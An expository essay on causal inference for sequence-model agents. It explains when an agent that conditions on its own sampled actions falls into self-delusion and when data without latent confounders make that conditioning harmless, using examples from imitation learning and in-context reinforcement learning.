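# When an AI agent can safely treat its own actions as evidence

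## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own actions as evidence?

A sequence model is a program that gives a probability for the next item in a sequence, given all the items before it. The items can be words, camera images, button presses or the joint movements of a robot arm. A model that has learned from recordings of behaviour gives a probability for what the expert, the person or program that produced the recorded actions, would do next. Carrying out the actions it predicts turns the model into an agent.

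The agent's own action then becomes part of the sequence, and the model treats it like the actions in the recordings, as the choice of an expert who had reasons for it. If the experts' reasons involved facts that the model cannot see, the model infers such facts from an action it picked itself, perhaps at random. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this error in *Shaking the foundations* and called it self-delusion. Self-delusion is a false belief about the world that a model acquires by conditioning on its own action, which means updating its beliefs on that action as it would on any other evidence. They also named two situations in which the error should do no harm.

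### Prediction and latent variables

Training adjusts a sequence model to give high probability to the item that actually came next. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.

Many sequences depend on a latent variable, which shapes them but does not appear in them. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses a coin as its simplest case. Each sequence comes from a new coin that is equally likely to land on 1 either 20% or 80% of the time, and the model receives the tosses but not the bias. The prior, which is the distribution over the biases before the first toss, therefore gives each a probability of 1/2. If the first toss is a 1, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by that coin's chance of landing on 1, then rescales the results to add up to one. The 80% coin now has probability 0.8. This updated distribution is the posterior,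 and the forecast for the next toss averages the two coins' chances of landing on 1, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second 1 raises the posterior probability of the 80% coin to about 0.94.

A model can learn this arithmetic through training. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give the standard proof that the predictor with the lowest expected log loss averages over the latent variable with posterior weights. They then trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial tasks with a known exact answer. The uncertainty in the networks' predictions was within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact value. The results for Feder and Urbanke's coins are similar. Over 256 tosses, the total log loss of a transformer trained only on the two biases was 2.293 bits lower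 than that of one trained on every bias between 0 and 1. The difference between the two exact Bayesian calculations is 2.290 bits.

These are toy tasks, and nobody can compute the exact posterior for ordinary text to make the same comparison. But the training objective is the same for any sequence, and it rewards a model for inferring latent variables from whatever evidence the sequence contains. In recordings of an expert, the expert's actions are often some of the best evidence.

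### From predictor to agent

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind system that illustrates the conversion in practice. Gato is a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, and its training data covered 604 tasks, including Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Most of the recorded behaviour in simulated tasks came from other programs that had each learned one task.

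To play a game, Gato first receives the screen as a string of tokens, the numbered units that represent all its data. It outputs probabilities for the next action, the software samples an action from these probabilities, and the game console carries it out. The action and the resulting screen join the history (the actions and observations so far that are visible to the model), and the cycle repeats. The history has the same format as the training recordings, but the new button presses in it are sampled from Gato's probabilities instead of recorded from an expert.

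Training agents to imitate recordings has grown since then. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on recorded human gameplay and on public videos, using a second model to fill in the videos' missing actions. *NitroGen* (2026) scaled the approach to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

Next-item training gives a model no reason to notice which actions are its own, because its outputs never affect what it reads next during that training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how uncertain a language model's predictions were when it read its own text and when it read text from other models. For the version of Llama-3.1-70B that had only been through next-item training, the uncertainty was nearly identical in both cases. A difference appears after the further training that turns such a model into a chat assistant,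 but that difference alone doesn't mean the model updates its beliefs correctly.

### A prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to a single choice. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely, and the aim is to open the box with the prize. Let θ be the number of the prize box, *a* the number of the box opened, and *o* the outcome, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. An expert who knows θ opens the right box every time. A sequence model then learns from recordings of the expert that include *a* and *o* but omit θ. Half of the recordings show box 1 and a prize, half show box 2 and a prize, and none shows a frog.

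In the first case, the model watches the expert. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is the best possible prediction without knowing θ. The expert then opens box 1. Only one arrangement is compatible with that choice, so the posterior puts probability 1 on θ = 1, and the model predicts the prize with certainty and is always right.

When the model itself chooses, it still gives each box probability 1/2, so sampling an action amounts to tossing a coin. If it samples box 1, it adds "box 1" to the history, updates as before, and again predicts with probability 1 that the prize is there. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was in box 2. The true chance is 1/2 either way, because the sampled choice doesn't depend on where the prize is.

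The difference between the mistaken update and the correct one is a single factor in Bayes' rule. Conditioning on both the action and the observation gives the rule below, where ∝ means that the products for the different values of θ still have to be rescaled so that they add up to one:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid \theta, a) \times P(a \mid \theta) \times P(\theta).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the expert would open box *a* if the prize were in box θ. Here it is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't, which is why one action settles everything. For an action that the model generated without access to θ, the factor has no business being there, and the correct rule leaves it out:

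$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid \theta, a) \times P(\theta).$$

The notation do(*a*) comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. It stands for intervening, which means updating as if the action had been set from outside, so that only its effects carry information. Before the box is opened, the agent has observed nothing, so the second rule leaves the prior unchanged and each arrangement keeps its probability of 1/2. The forecast for the prize is then 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, which is correct.

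If a frog jumps out of box 1, the intervening model assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 2. The conditioning model can't assign probabilities, because its product is zero for both arrangements and two zeros can't be rescaled to add up to one. This happens because an infallible expert would never have opened a box with a frog in it. The error is smaller with a fallible expert, but it remains. If the expert picks the right box nine times out of ten, the conditioning model assigns probability 0.9 to finding the prize after its own coin toss.

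### Why the same update is right for an observer

An action is evidence about θ only if θ influenced it. The expert knows where the prize is and acts on that knowledge, so an observer who ignored the expert's choice would lose good information. When the model samples an action, θ has no such influence. Intervening accounts for this by replacing the expert's rule for choosing, $P(a \mid \theta)$, with one that is the same for every θ and so cancels out in the rescaling. The action's own effects remain in the calculation, because opening box 1 still determines that the contents of box 1 come out.

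Better learning does not help, because the model has already learned the recordings correctly. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who knows whether a price is about to rise or fall. In the recordings, the trader's purchases and sales are both followed by profit. A model that has learned these recordings perfectly and then trades on its own samples will predict a profit whatever it does, but it will lose half the time. Training a larger model on more of the same recordings only brings it closer to that prediction.

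The recordings alone also don't determine which update is correct. Ortega and colleagues imagine reversing the order of events, so that the prize goes into a box only after someone has chosen that box. Opening box 1 then causes the prize to be there, and certainty is justified. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so someone has to specify the causal story behind them.

### Where the idea came from

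Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun raised the problem long before people built agents from large transformers. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) argued that it makes no sense to draw inferences from one's own actions, and proposed a "Bayesian control rule" that drops the evidence from them. Their longer paper, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008; journal version 2010), adds conditions under which an agent that follows the rule comes to act like the right expert.

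The conference paper also has a small simulation in which the error feeds on itself. There are two possible worlds. In one, the expert's action is a 1 with probability 0.9 and the observation is a 1 with probability 0.6; in the other, the same numbers apply to 0. An agent that conditions on everything multiplies its odds between the worlds by 9, up or down, for each action of its own, and by only 1.5 for each observation. One sampled action therefore outweighs five observations. Once the odds lean towards the wrong world, the agent mostly samples the actions that belong to that world, and each of those tilts the odds further. Some runs settled on the right world and others on the wrong one. The agent that followed the control rule always found the right one. (Ortega and colleagues later got similar behaviour from a simulated row of five slot machines.)

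Reed and colleagues took this risk into account when building Gato. They note that sampled actions could steer it towards the wrong task when several tasks share the same kinds of observations and actions. To show Gato which task they want, they begin the history with a successful demonstration of it. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because different ways of building the demonstration performed about equally well in preliminary tests. They attribute the similar results to Gato's short memory of 1,024 tokens, which often holds only a few moments of play.

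### The two exemptions

None of this makes conditioning harmful everywhere, and the conclusion of *Shaking the foundations* names two exemptions.

One case where the two rules agree is a sequence without a latent confounder, which is a latent variable that influences both the recorded actions and the observations that follow them, beyond what the history shows. The location of the prize is a latent confounder because it determines both which box the expert opens and what comes out. If the expert had been guessing, $P(a \mid \theta)$ would have been 1/2 for both arrangements, the factor would have cancelled, and the two rules would have given the same answer. This is a standard result about causation. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) relies on it, starting from the observation that ordinary training on logged interactions can teach a model the true effects of actions if the model sees the full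 state, nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome, and there is enough data on the relevant situations.

The other exemption is for informative observations, which leave little uncertainty about the latent variables that drove the expert. If the boxes had glass lids, the model could see the prize before acting. Its own choice would then add no information, and conditioning and intervening would lead to the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues remark that in many domains the observations are rich enough to identify the task. Where the observations leave slight uncertainty, they write that the effect "can be reasonably assumed to be negligible".

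That is an assumption, as the wording makes clear. The paper gives no proof, no measure of how informative an observation is, and no threshold above which an agent would be safe. The two predictions differ little when observations are very informative. But when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more data, the predictions can differ enough to produce absurd conversations. In one imagined example, a fast-food assistant keeps returning to a menu item the customer has already corrected.

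The exemption for sequences without a confounder either applies or doesn't, though it may be difficult to establish that nothing hidden influenced an expert. Observations can be more or less informative, and the simulation with two worlds suggests comparing their strength as evidence with that of the false evidence from the agent's own actions. Every observation in that simulation carried some information about the true world, but the false evidence was much stronger and outweighed them, so it is evidently not enough for observations to be informative in the everyday sense. When do $P(\theta \mid a, o)$ and $P(\theta \mid do(a), o)$ agree, exactly or nearly?

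## Under what conditions is conditioning exactly right?

The conditioning posterior differs from the intervening one by one factor for each action in the history, the probability that the expert would choose that action given θ. Conditioning is exactly right when none of these factors depends on θ, because they then cancel when the posterior is normalized.

### When the action terms cancel

Let $a_t$ be the action in round *t*, $o_t$ the observation that follows it, and $h_t$ the history just before the action. The latent variable θ can have many parts, and it covers everything relevant that the history doesn't show. After *T* rounds, conditioning on everything gives

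$$P(\theta \mid a_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t, \theta) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, \theta).$$

The right-hand side is the prior times the action terms times the observation terms. Intervening on the actions removes the middle product:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a_{1:T}), o_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, \theta).$$

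Now suppose that at every step the history already accounts for any influence of θ on the expert's choice:

$$P(a_t \mid h_t, \theta) = P(a_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ still possible given } h_t.$$

Each action term then has the same value for every θ, so it cancels in the rescaling. The two posteriors are therefore identical, and so are their forecasts. Recordings in which every action meets this condition are compliant data.

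The agent's behaviour also comes out right. It samples from $P(a_t \mid h_t)$, which is exactly how the expert chose, and the world responds to it as it did to the expert. The sequences that the agent produces therefore have the same distribution as the recordings, including how often things turn out well. (This assumes a model that has learned the recordings perfectly, which no real model has.)

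Only the actions the model generated itself have to meet the condition. Ortega and colleagues work through a four-word sentence in which a person types the first and third words, and the model supplies the second and then has to predict the fourth. The model has to drop only the term for the second word. The person's words remain ordinary evidence, including about what the person wants.

The condition also applies to each history separately. A driver might watch the brake lights ahead in heavy traffic and ignore them on an empty road, so the action terms would cancel for only some histories. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies imitation with this kind of dependence.

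### Back doors

A causal diagram expresses the same condition without numbers. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second.

Pearl, in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), motivates the idea with a barometer. A low reading is evidence of a storm unless someone produced it by tampering with the instrument. Pearl represents tampering as replacing the mechanism that normally sets the reading while leaving every other mechanism in place. In the formula for the joint probability of all the variables, this means dividing by the probability of the reading given its direct causes, which removes the action term.

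Pearl's calculus has three rules for turning statements about interventions into other statements, and the second concerns the exchange of an intervention for an observation:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w).$$

For an agent, *z* can be the current action, *x* the earlier actions, *w* the observations so far and *y* what happens next. To check whether the equation holds, one erases the arrows that leave *z* and the arrows that enter *x*, then looks for paths that still connect *z* with *y*. These are called back-door paths because they reach *z* through an arrow pointing into it. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) explains that the equation holds whenever *x* and *w* block every back-door path. In the prize-or-frog problem, a back-door path runs from the action to the location of the prize and on to the outcome, and nothing visible blocks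 it.

If a back-door path is open, conditioning can give the wrong answer, but it doesn't always. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) proves that whenever a diagram fails the test for the second rule, at least one model with that diagram gives different answers for conditioning and intervening. In another model with the same arrows, the numbers might happen to cancel out, so that the two answers agree. If the diagram passes the test, they agree in every model that fits it.

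### Ignorability and sequential randomisation

Statisticians had reached much the same condition from the study of medical treatments. In Rubin's *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects* (1978), the mechanism that assigns treatments to patients is ignorable if it is a known probabilistic function of recorded values, such as a lottery whose odds depend on the age in the patient's file. If a doctor also considers how ill the patient looks but doesn't record it, a Bayesian analyst has to model how the doctor decides. *Info Intervention* (2019) notes that the back-door criterion is equivalent to a later form of ignorability.

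The doctor's choice carries information that the analyst is missing. The agent has the opposite problem, because its choice carries no information but the model updates as if it did. Both problems come from the factor $P(a \mid h, \theta)$ and disappear when it doesn't vary with θ.

When treatments are given over time, the condition has to cover the whole sequence. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), Robins considered workers exposed to a harmful substance. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so leaving is both a risk factor for death and a cause of lower exposure later. Robins's approach relies on sequential randomisation, the condition that each new treatment is as good as random given the recorded past. *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment* (2010) shows how this assumption, also known as "no unmeasured confounders",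 lets an analyst apply probabilities from observed behaviour to interventions.

Pearl and Robins's *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (1995) brings the two traditions together. It covers how to evaluate a plan by watching other planners whose reasons are partly unknown. In its example, doctors give AIDS patients bactrim, a drug that prevents a lung infection called PCP. One doctor chooses a first dose $x_1$ after looking at the patient's history of PCP, which nobody recorded for the analysis. A second doctor then chooses the dose $x_2$, taking into account whether the patient has had a new episode, *z*. New episodes depend partly on the earlier history and partly on the patient's immune status, which is also hidden and affects survival, *y*.

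Despite the missing history, an analyst can compute the survival rate under any two doses fixed in advance:

$$P(y \mid do(x_1), do(x_2)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x_1, z, x_2)\, P(z \mid x_1).$$

The unrecorded history is connected to survival only through the new episode. The episode is a collider on that path, meaning that two of the path's arrows point into it. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on it or one of its effects. Observing it opens the path, because evidence for one of its causes can then make the other less likely.

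This matters for a sequence model, which reads the new episode before predicting what comes next. Suppose that doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with a history of PCP. A model that has sampled a prescription itself will infer such a history, attribute the new episode to it and give too little weight to the patient's immune status. Its forecast of survival after the episode will therefore be wrong. Its earlier forecast of how likely the episode was will also be wrong, but the two errors offset each other in the sum above, so the analyst's average is right. A method that correctly evaluates a fixed plan can thus be unsound for an agent that updates its beliefs along the way.

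### Four harmless cases

Latent variables do harm only when they are confounders. Nearly all data have some latent variables, and sequence models are adaptable because they learn about them from the history. Four kinds of data are free of the problem of latent confounders, for somewhat different reasons.

**Everything the expert used is in the history.** Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, and a test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others. The doctor prescribes an antibiotic to 90% of patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative. The history includes the test result but not whether the patient is infected. After a positive test, the probability of infection is 0.8. It is still 0.8 after the prescription, because the doctor knows nothing about the infection beyond the test result and so prescribes with probability 0.9 whether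 or not the patient is infected. A model that samples the prescription itself can therefore safely condition on it.

If the test results are missing from the records, the same doctor appears to prescribe to 74% of infected patients and 26% of the others. A prescription then raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.74. This inference is sound for the doctor's patients, but not for a patient whose prescription the model wrote. Pearl's paper gives the general result behind this example. Given an action and all its direct causes, whether someone set the action or it arose in the usual way makes no difference to anything else.

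A record of the expert's opinion can be a poor substitute for the evidence behind it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a broad class of nearly rational decision makers, actions carry no further information about the true state once the decision maker's actual belief is known. They also asked language models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a decision about the same case. The decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that the reported probabilities did not, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Recordings of only the reported probabilities and the decisions would therefore still have some confounding.

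**The latent variable affects outcomes but not actions.** One of two slot machines pays out three times in four and the other once in four. A gambler who doesn't know which is which picks one at random, stays with it after a win and switches after a loss. If machine 1 pays out on the first pull, the probability that it is the better machine is 0.75. The gambler always stays after a win, so choosing machine 1 again leaves that probability at 0.75.

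If the player is instead an insider who picks the better machine nine times in ten, the same two pulls and one win multiply the odds in favour of machine 1 by 9, 3 and 9, which gives a probability of about 0.996. If a model trained on the insider's play made those pulls itself, the correct probability would still be 0.75.

Which machine is better does affect the uninformed gambler's later choices, but only through payouts that appear in the history. If the first payout were hidden, the second pull would be evidence of a win. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) derives the general version. Its learner never sees the context, a latent variable that stays fixed for a whole episode, so the learner's actions depend on the context only through the states it has encountered. The posterior over the context has no action terms when this learner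 produced the sequence, but keeps them when an expert who sees the context produced it.

**The latent variable affects actions but no observation.** Someone writes to a library to ask about its opening hours. Half of all such writers prefer British spelling and half American, each using the preferred spelling 95% of the time, and the library's answer doesn't depend on spelling. After a model samples "colour" in the message, it assigns probability 0.95 to the writer preferring British spelling, and 0.905 to British spelling in the next word where the two differ. Its samples soon settle into one style, determined by chance, but its forecast of the library's answer doesn't change.

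To see why, let φ be the writer's taste and ψ the facts that determine the answer, and suppose that the two are independent to begin with. The posterior then splits into two parts:

$$P(\varphi, \psi \mid a_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) \;\propto\; \Big[P(\varphi)\prod_t P(a_t \mid h_t, \varphi)\Big] \times \Big[P(\psi)\prod_t P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t, \psi)\Big].$$

Forecasts of observations use only the second bracket, which contains no action terms. The action terms in the first bracket don't cancel here, so conditioning and intervening produce different behaviour. Intervening would leave the two tastes equally likely after every word, so the letter would mix spellings at random. Conditioning is usually preferable for matters of style.

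φ and ψ must be independent. If writers who use British spelling mostly write to British libraries, and the model's input doesn't identify the library, sampling "colour" will change the model's forecast of the opening hours, because the writer's country is a confounder.

**The model generates the whole sequence alone.** The probability of any sequence is the product of the probability of its first item, that of the second given the first, and so on:

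$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}).$$

The chain rule of probability holds whatever latent variables lie behind the data. A model that samples items from left to right, conditioning on each one, therefore samples correctly from the joint distribution. For the coins that land on 1 either 20% or 80% of the time, such a model produces two 1s in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, the same as picking a coin at random and tossing it twice. Treating the first toss as an intervention would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if someone had picked a new coin at random between tosses.

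A fair sample is only as good as the recordings, and it gives no new information about the outside world. A model that writes both parts of the prize-or-frog problem, the choice of box and the outcome, will always describe an expert who finds the prize, which is a perfect sample of the recordings. But if the outcome comes from a real box, the model is no longer generating everything itself, and its certainty about the prize is again a delusion.

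### Imitating an expert who knew more

Correct beliefs don't guarantee that an agent will do as well as the expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) study when an agent can match the expert. They call an outcome imitable if the learner can use the observed data and the causal diagram to find a policy that gives the outcome the same distribution as it has under the expert. The policy must do this in every model that fits the diagram, even though the learner never sees the outcome.

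If the learner sees all the direct causes of the expert's action, and the action shares no hidden cause with anything else, the learner can copy the expert's probabilities. The doctor whose test results are on file is an example. Zhang and colleagues present this as a causal justification for behavioural cloning, the standard method of training an agent to predict an expert's actions.

When the learner sees less than the expert, imitation is possible if and only if some set of variables, visible to the learner before it acts, blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome. The learner then samples its action from the expert's action probabilities given those variables.

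Their example of failure uses drone recordings of traffic, which show positions and speeds but not the brake lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version with binary variables, the right action depends on whether the brake light matches a visible signal, and the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever that signal is. The human driver always succeeds, but a learner that perfectly reproduces the driver's action probabilities succeeds half the time. If the brake light influenced the driver but had no bearing on the outcome, the learner would do exactly as well as the driver, as in the case of the writer's taste.

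Giving the learner more information can make its imitation worse. In a variant of the traffic example, the learner also sees a car on the left braking. The brake light ahead influences both the left car and the driver, while the weather influences both the left car and the outcome. The left car's braking is therefore a collider, and conditioning on it opens a path from the driver's action through the light and the weather to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues trained one imitator without this variable and one with it. The distance between the imitator's distribution of outcomes and the expert's was 0.0018 without the variable and 0.2937 with it. An ordinary sequence model conditions on its whole history, with no mechanism for leaving such a variable out.

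Knowing the true effects of one's actions isn't enough either. In another of their examples, the expert sees a hidden coin and succeeds by matching it. With complete records, an analyst could work out that either action, chosen without seeing the coin, succeeds half the time. This answers the causal question correctly, but no policy can use it to match the expert's perfect score. Intervening removes the false belief but doesn't supply the information the expert had.

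A learner can sometimes use the data to match the expert's performance in a case that the diagram alone would rule out. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a hidden confounder in which the expert succeeds 82% of the time. Copying how often the expert takes each action would succeed only about 70% of the time, but always taking one particular action would succeed 82%. The learner can discover this because the data include an intermediate variable through which the action has its whole effect.

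### When the agent acts more than once

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) extends the analysis to sequences of actions. Its first example is a driver who responds to car horns that the learner can't hear. In the toy version, signals for the front, rear and side of the car determine whether a horn sounds. A learner with cameras in all three directions can infer whether a horn sounded and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, it can do no better than chance.

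When there are several actions, the sequential back-door test from Pearl and Robins doesn't settle whether imitation is possible. Kumor and colleagues construct a counterexample with two hidden coins and the same pattern of hidden causes as the bactrim study. The expert's first action copies the first coin, and the next observation shows only whether the two coins differ. The second action copies that observation, and the expert always succeeds. The diagram passes the test, but an imitator that can't see the coins succeeds half the time whatever it does.

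A conditioning model would also overestimate its chance of success here. It samples its first action at random but treats that action as a copy of the first coin. Together with the observation, the action then seems to reveal the second coin, so the model copies the expert's second action and predicts success with certainty.

Kumor and colleagues prove that imitation is possible exactly when every action passes their own test. The test checks the actions in reverse order, treating all later actions as the imitator's rather than the expert's. An action passes if visible variables block its back-door paths to the outcome, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the imitator carries out the later actions.

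The second way of passing allows a later action to repair an earlier one. Suppose the expert's first action reflects a hidden fact and the second simply follows up on the first. Between the two, the imitator sees a separate sign of the hidden fact. It has to guess the first action, but it can still match the expert's results if it bases the second on the new sign alone. A sequence model trained on the recordings would instead learn to predict the second action from the consequences of the first, so when it acts, it would base its second action on the consequences of its own guess.

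Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams to see how much the choice of variables matters in less contrived cases. In a diagram where a later action can repair an earlier one, the average gap between the expert's result and the imitator's was 0.04% with the variables their method selects and 0.26% with all the visible variables. The second gap is real but tiny, presumably because success in a random model seldom depends as heavily on a hidden variable as it does in the constructed examples. A designer can therefore learn from a failed test that the agent could do badly, but can learn very little about how badly it will do.

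*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports something similar for a simulated robot walking through a maze. The selected variables include the robot's position, joint angles and velocities but exclude a compass reading. A policy based on the remaining variables can still approximate the expert even when the robot's orientation is hidden and the condition for exact imitation fails. With such a policy, the robot reached its goal in a medium-sized maze.

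The impossibility results also depend on the hidden information staying hidden. Swamy and colleagues interpret them as applying to features that influence the expert but aren't reflected anywhere else in what the learner sees. If a latent variable stays fixed for a whole episode and keeps affecting the observations, the learner may eventually identify it. The learner can't match the expert's first action, but its average performance over a long episode can still approach the expert's if it can recover from early mistakes.

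All of these tests start from a causal diagram, which recordings alone can't supply. Kumor and colleagues name the need for a diagram as a limitation of their method. Anyone relying on the exact condition has to know what the expert could see when choosing each action, and that depends on who or what produced the data.

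## Which training data are free of latent confounders?

A person who guesses which box holds the prize will sometimes leave the same recording as an expert who knows, with box 1 chosen and a prize found. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize was and the guesser's isn't, but the recording doesn't show who made the choice. Telling whether data are free of latent confounders therefore requires knowing how they were produced.

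In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) explicitly require compliance in training data and work out the consequences. They study reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer trains on many small tasks. The simplest kind is a row of five slot machines, or arms, whose average payouts are random numbers between 0 and 1. To make a training example, a program draws a task and records up to 500 pulls and their payouts, which form the context. It then labels the example with the best arm. The transformer reads the context, but not the average payouts, and learns to predict the label. In tasks with several states, such as positions in a room, the example also includes a state, and the label is the best action there.

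In a new task, the trained model starts with an empty context. It samples an arm from its predictions, adds the pull and the payout to the context, and predicts again, while its parameters stay fixed. Although nobody trained it to explore, it lost about as little reward by pulling worse arms as two standard exploration algorithms did.

Another program chose the pulls in the context during training, but now the model chooses them itself, which can lead to self-delusion. Lee and colleagues rule this out by requiring training contexts to be compliant, meaning that the task influences an action only through the current state and the earlier entries in the context. The label doesn't have to meet this condition.

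Their main theorem compares the model with posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. A posterior sampler draws one task from its posterior, acts as would be best in that task, and updates the posterior on the results. The theorem applies to a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly, from compliant contexts that cover every relevant case. In any task, such a model produces each sequence of states and actions with the same probability as a posterior sampler whose prior is the training distribution over tasks. (*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, from 2026, develops statistical tests of whether trained transformers behave this way.)

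When an episode lasts many steps, a posterior sampler keeps the task it has drawn until the episode ends, so a model that makes a new prediction at every step needs a way to stay with the same task. For the proof, Lee and colleagues add an input that lists the states and actions of the current episode, and they train the model with an expert's actions in that list. The model then conditions on its own actions, but only to stay consistent with the task it has drawn. When the episode ends, its results go into the context, where the actions no longer count as evidence about the real task. The experiments used a simpler version without the extra input.

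Lee and colleagues also prove that a perfectly trained model makes the same predictions whichever compliant source it learns from, as long as the sources can produce the same contexts, even at different frequencies. For such a model, a program that pulls arms at random is as good a source as one that quickly settles on the best arm. With limited training, a real network will presumably learn common contexts better than rare ones, so the choice of source can still matter in practice.

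### What changes when the context comes from an expert

One of the bandit experiments deliberately breaks the condition. In the original training data, a program drew random frequencies for the five arms and then shifted some of the pulls to a randomly chosen favourite arm. The favourite is a latent variable, but it is independent of the payouts. In the expert-biased data, the favourite was always the best arm. The share of pulls that went to it by design varied from 10% to 100% between contexts. Both datasets had 100,000 training examples.

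Lee and colleagues tested both models on new contexts with 0%, 50% or 100% expert pulls. The model with neutral training continued to resemble Thompson sampling. The model with expert-biased training behaved like a cautious rule that subtracts a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the average payout of an arm with *n* recorded pulls. This penalty favors arms with many pulls. The expert-biased model did better than the neutral model on expert-biased contexts, where more pulls were a sign of a better arm.

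Someone else produced all these contexts, so the model was right to treat an arm's popularity as evidence that it was the best. The model's own pulls, however, would be misleading evidence. Across the expert-biased training data, the first pull goes to the best arm with probability 0.64 and to each of the others with probability 0.09. Suppose a model starts with an empty context, samples an arm and receives a payout of 0.5. Under the experiment's payout distribution, the true chance that this arm is the best of the five is about 16%. A model that had learned the expert-biased data perfectly would put it at about 57%, because it would treat its own pull as an expert's. It would therefore probably pull the same arm again and count that pull as further evidence.

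### Common sources of data

Random exploration is the safest source, because random actions don't depend on the task and so carry no information about it. It can also be useful. In Dark Room, a simulated 10-by-10 room with a hidden goal, Lee and colleagues trained their model on contexts of 100 random steps, with the best moves as labels. In rooms with new goals, the model earned a reward of 61.5 when given random contexts that had earned an average of 1.1.

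A reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge of its task and learns about it from its own experience, so the complete record of its training is compliant. Lee and colleagues trained a model on such records in a ten-armed bandit experiment, where each context contained a whole run of 200 pulls by Thompson sampling. The model outperformed Thompson sampling because it had also learned how the payouts of different arms were related.

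Excerpts from a learning history can be confounded. This matters for Algorithm Distillation, a 2022 method that trains a transformer to predict a reinforcement learner's actions over the course of its training. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as trajectories from increasingly good policies, from which the transformer is meant to learn the process of improvement. In Lee and colleagues' version for Dark Room, the transformer sees only 100 steps at a time, while the original learner had up to 100,000. Late in its training, the learner walks straight to a goal it found hundreds of episodes earlier. If the excerpt leaves out the discovery, the direction of the walk is evidence of where the goal is, just as an expert's would be.

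This seems to have done little harm in Dark Room. Lee and colleagues also trained their own model on excerpts of this kind, and it performed about as well as with random contexts, or slightly better. This is probably because a single reward reveals the goal, so the actions add little information.

A model's own rollouts, in which it chose the actions and the environment responded, are compliant as long as the record includes everything the model saw. Keeping only the successful rollouts can make the data noncompliant. For example, if a model opens boxes at random with no information about their contents, half of its rollouts might end with a prize and half with a frog. If a developer keeps only those with a prize, the remaining data will match the expert's. A model trained on them will again be certain of finding a prize in any box it opens, even though no expert was involved.

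Demonstrations by experts with private information are the clearest case of confounded data. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) imagine drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that isn't visible on the road. A self-driving car trained on their recordings might conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes how the same problem can arise when data come from controlled environments with sensors that the final agent lacks.

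Whether recordings contain latent confounders therefore depends on which inputs the learner can see. In the simulated maze in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, the expert uses the robot's orientation as an input, so orientation is a confounder for an imitator that can't see it. When the missing input is available, adding it is the simplest remedy.

The expert may also be unaware of the hidden influence, for example when a gust of wind jolts both a pilot's hand and the drone. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers both hidden influences that the expert sees and those that the expert doesn't. It removes the effect of the second kind by using the earlier trajectory as an instrument, a source of variation in the action that is unrelated to the current gust.

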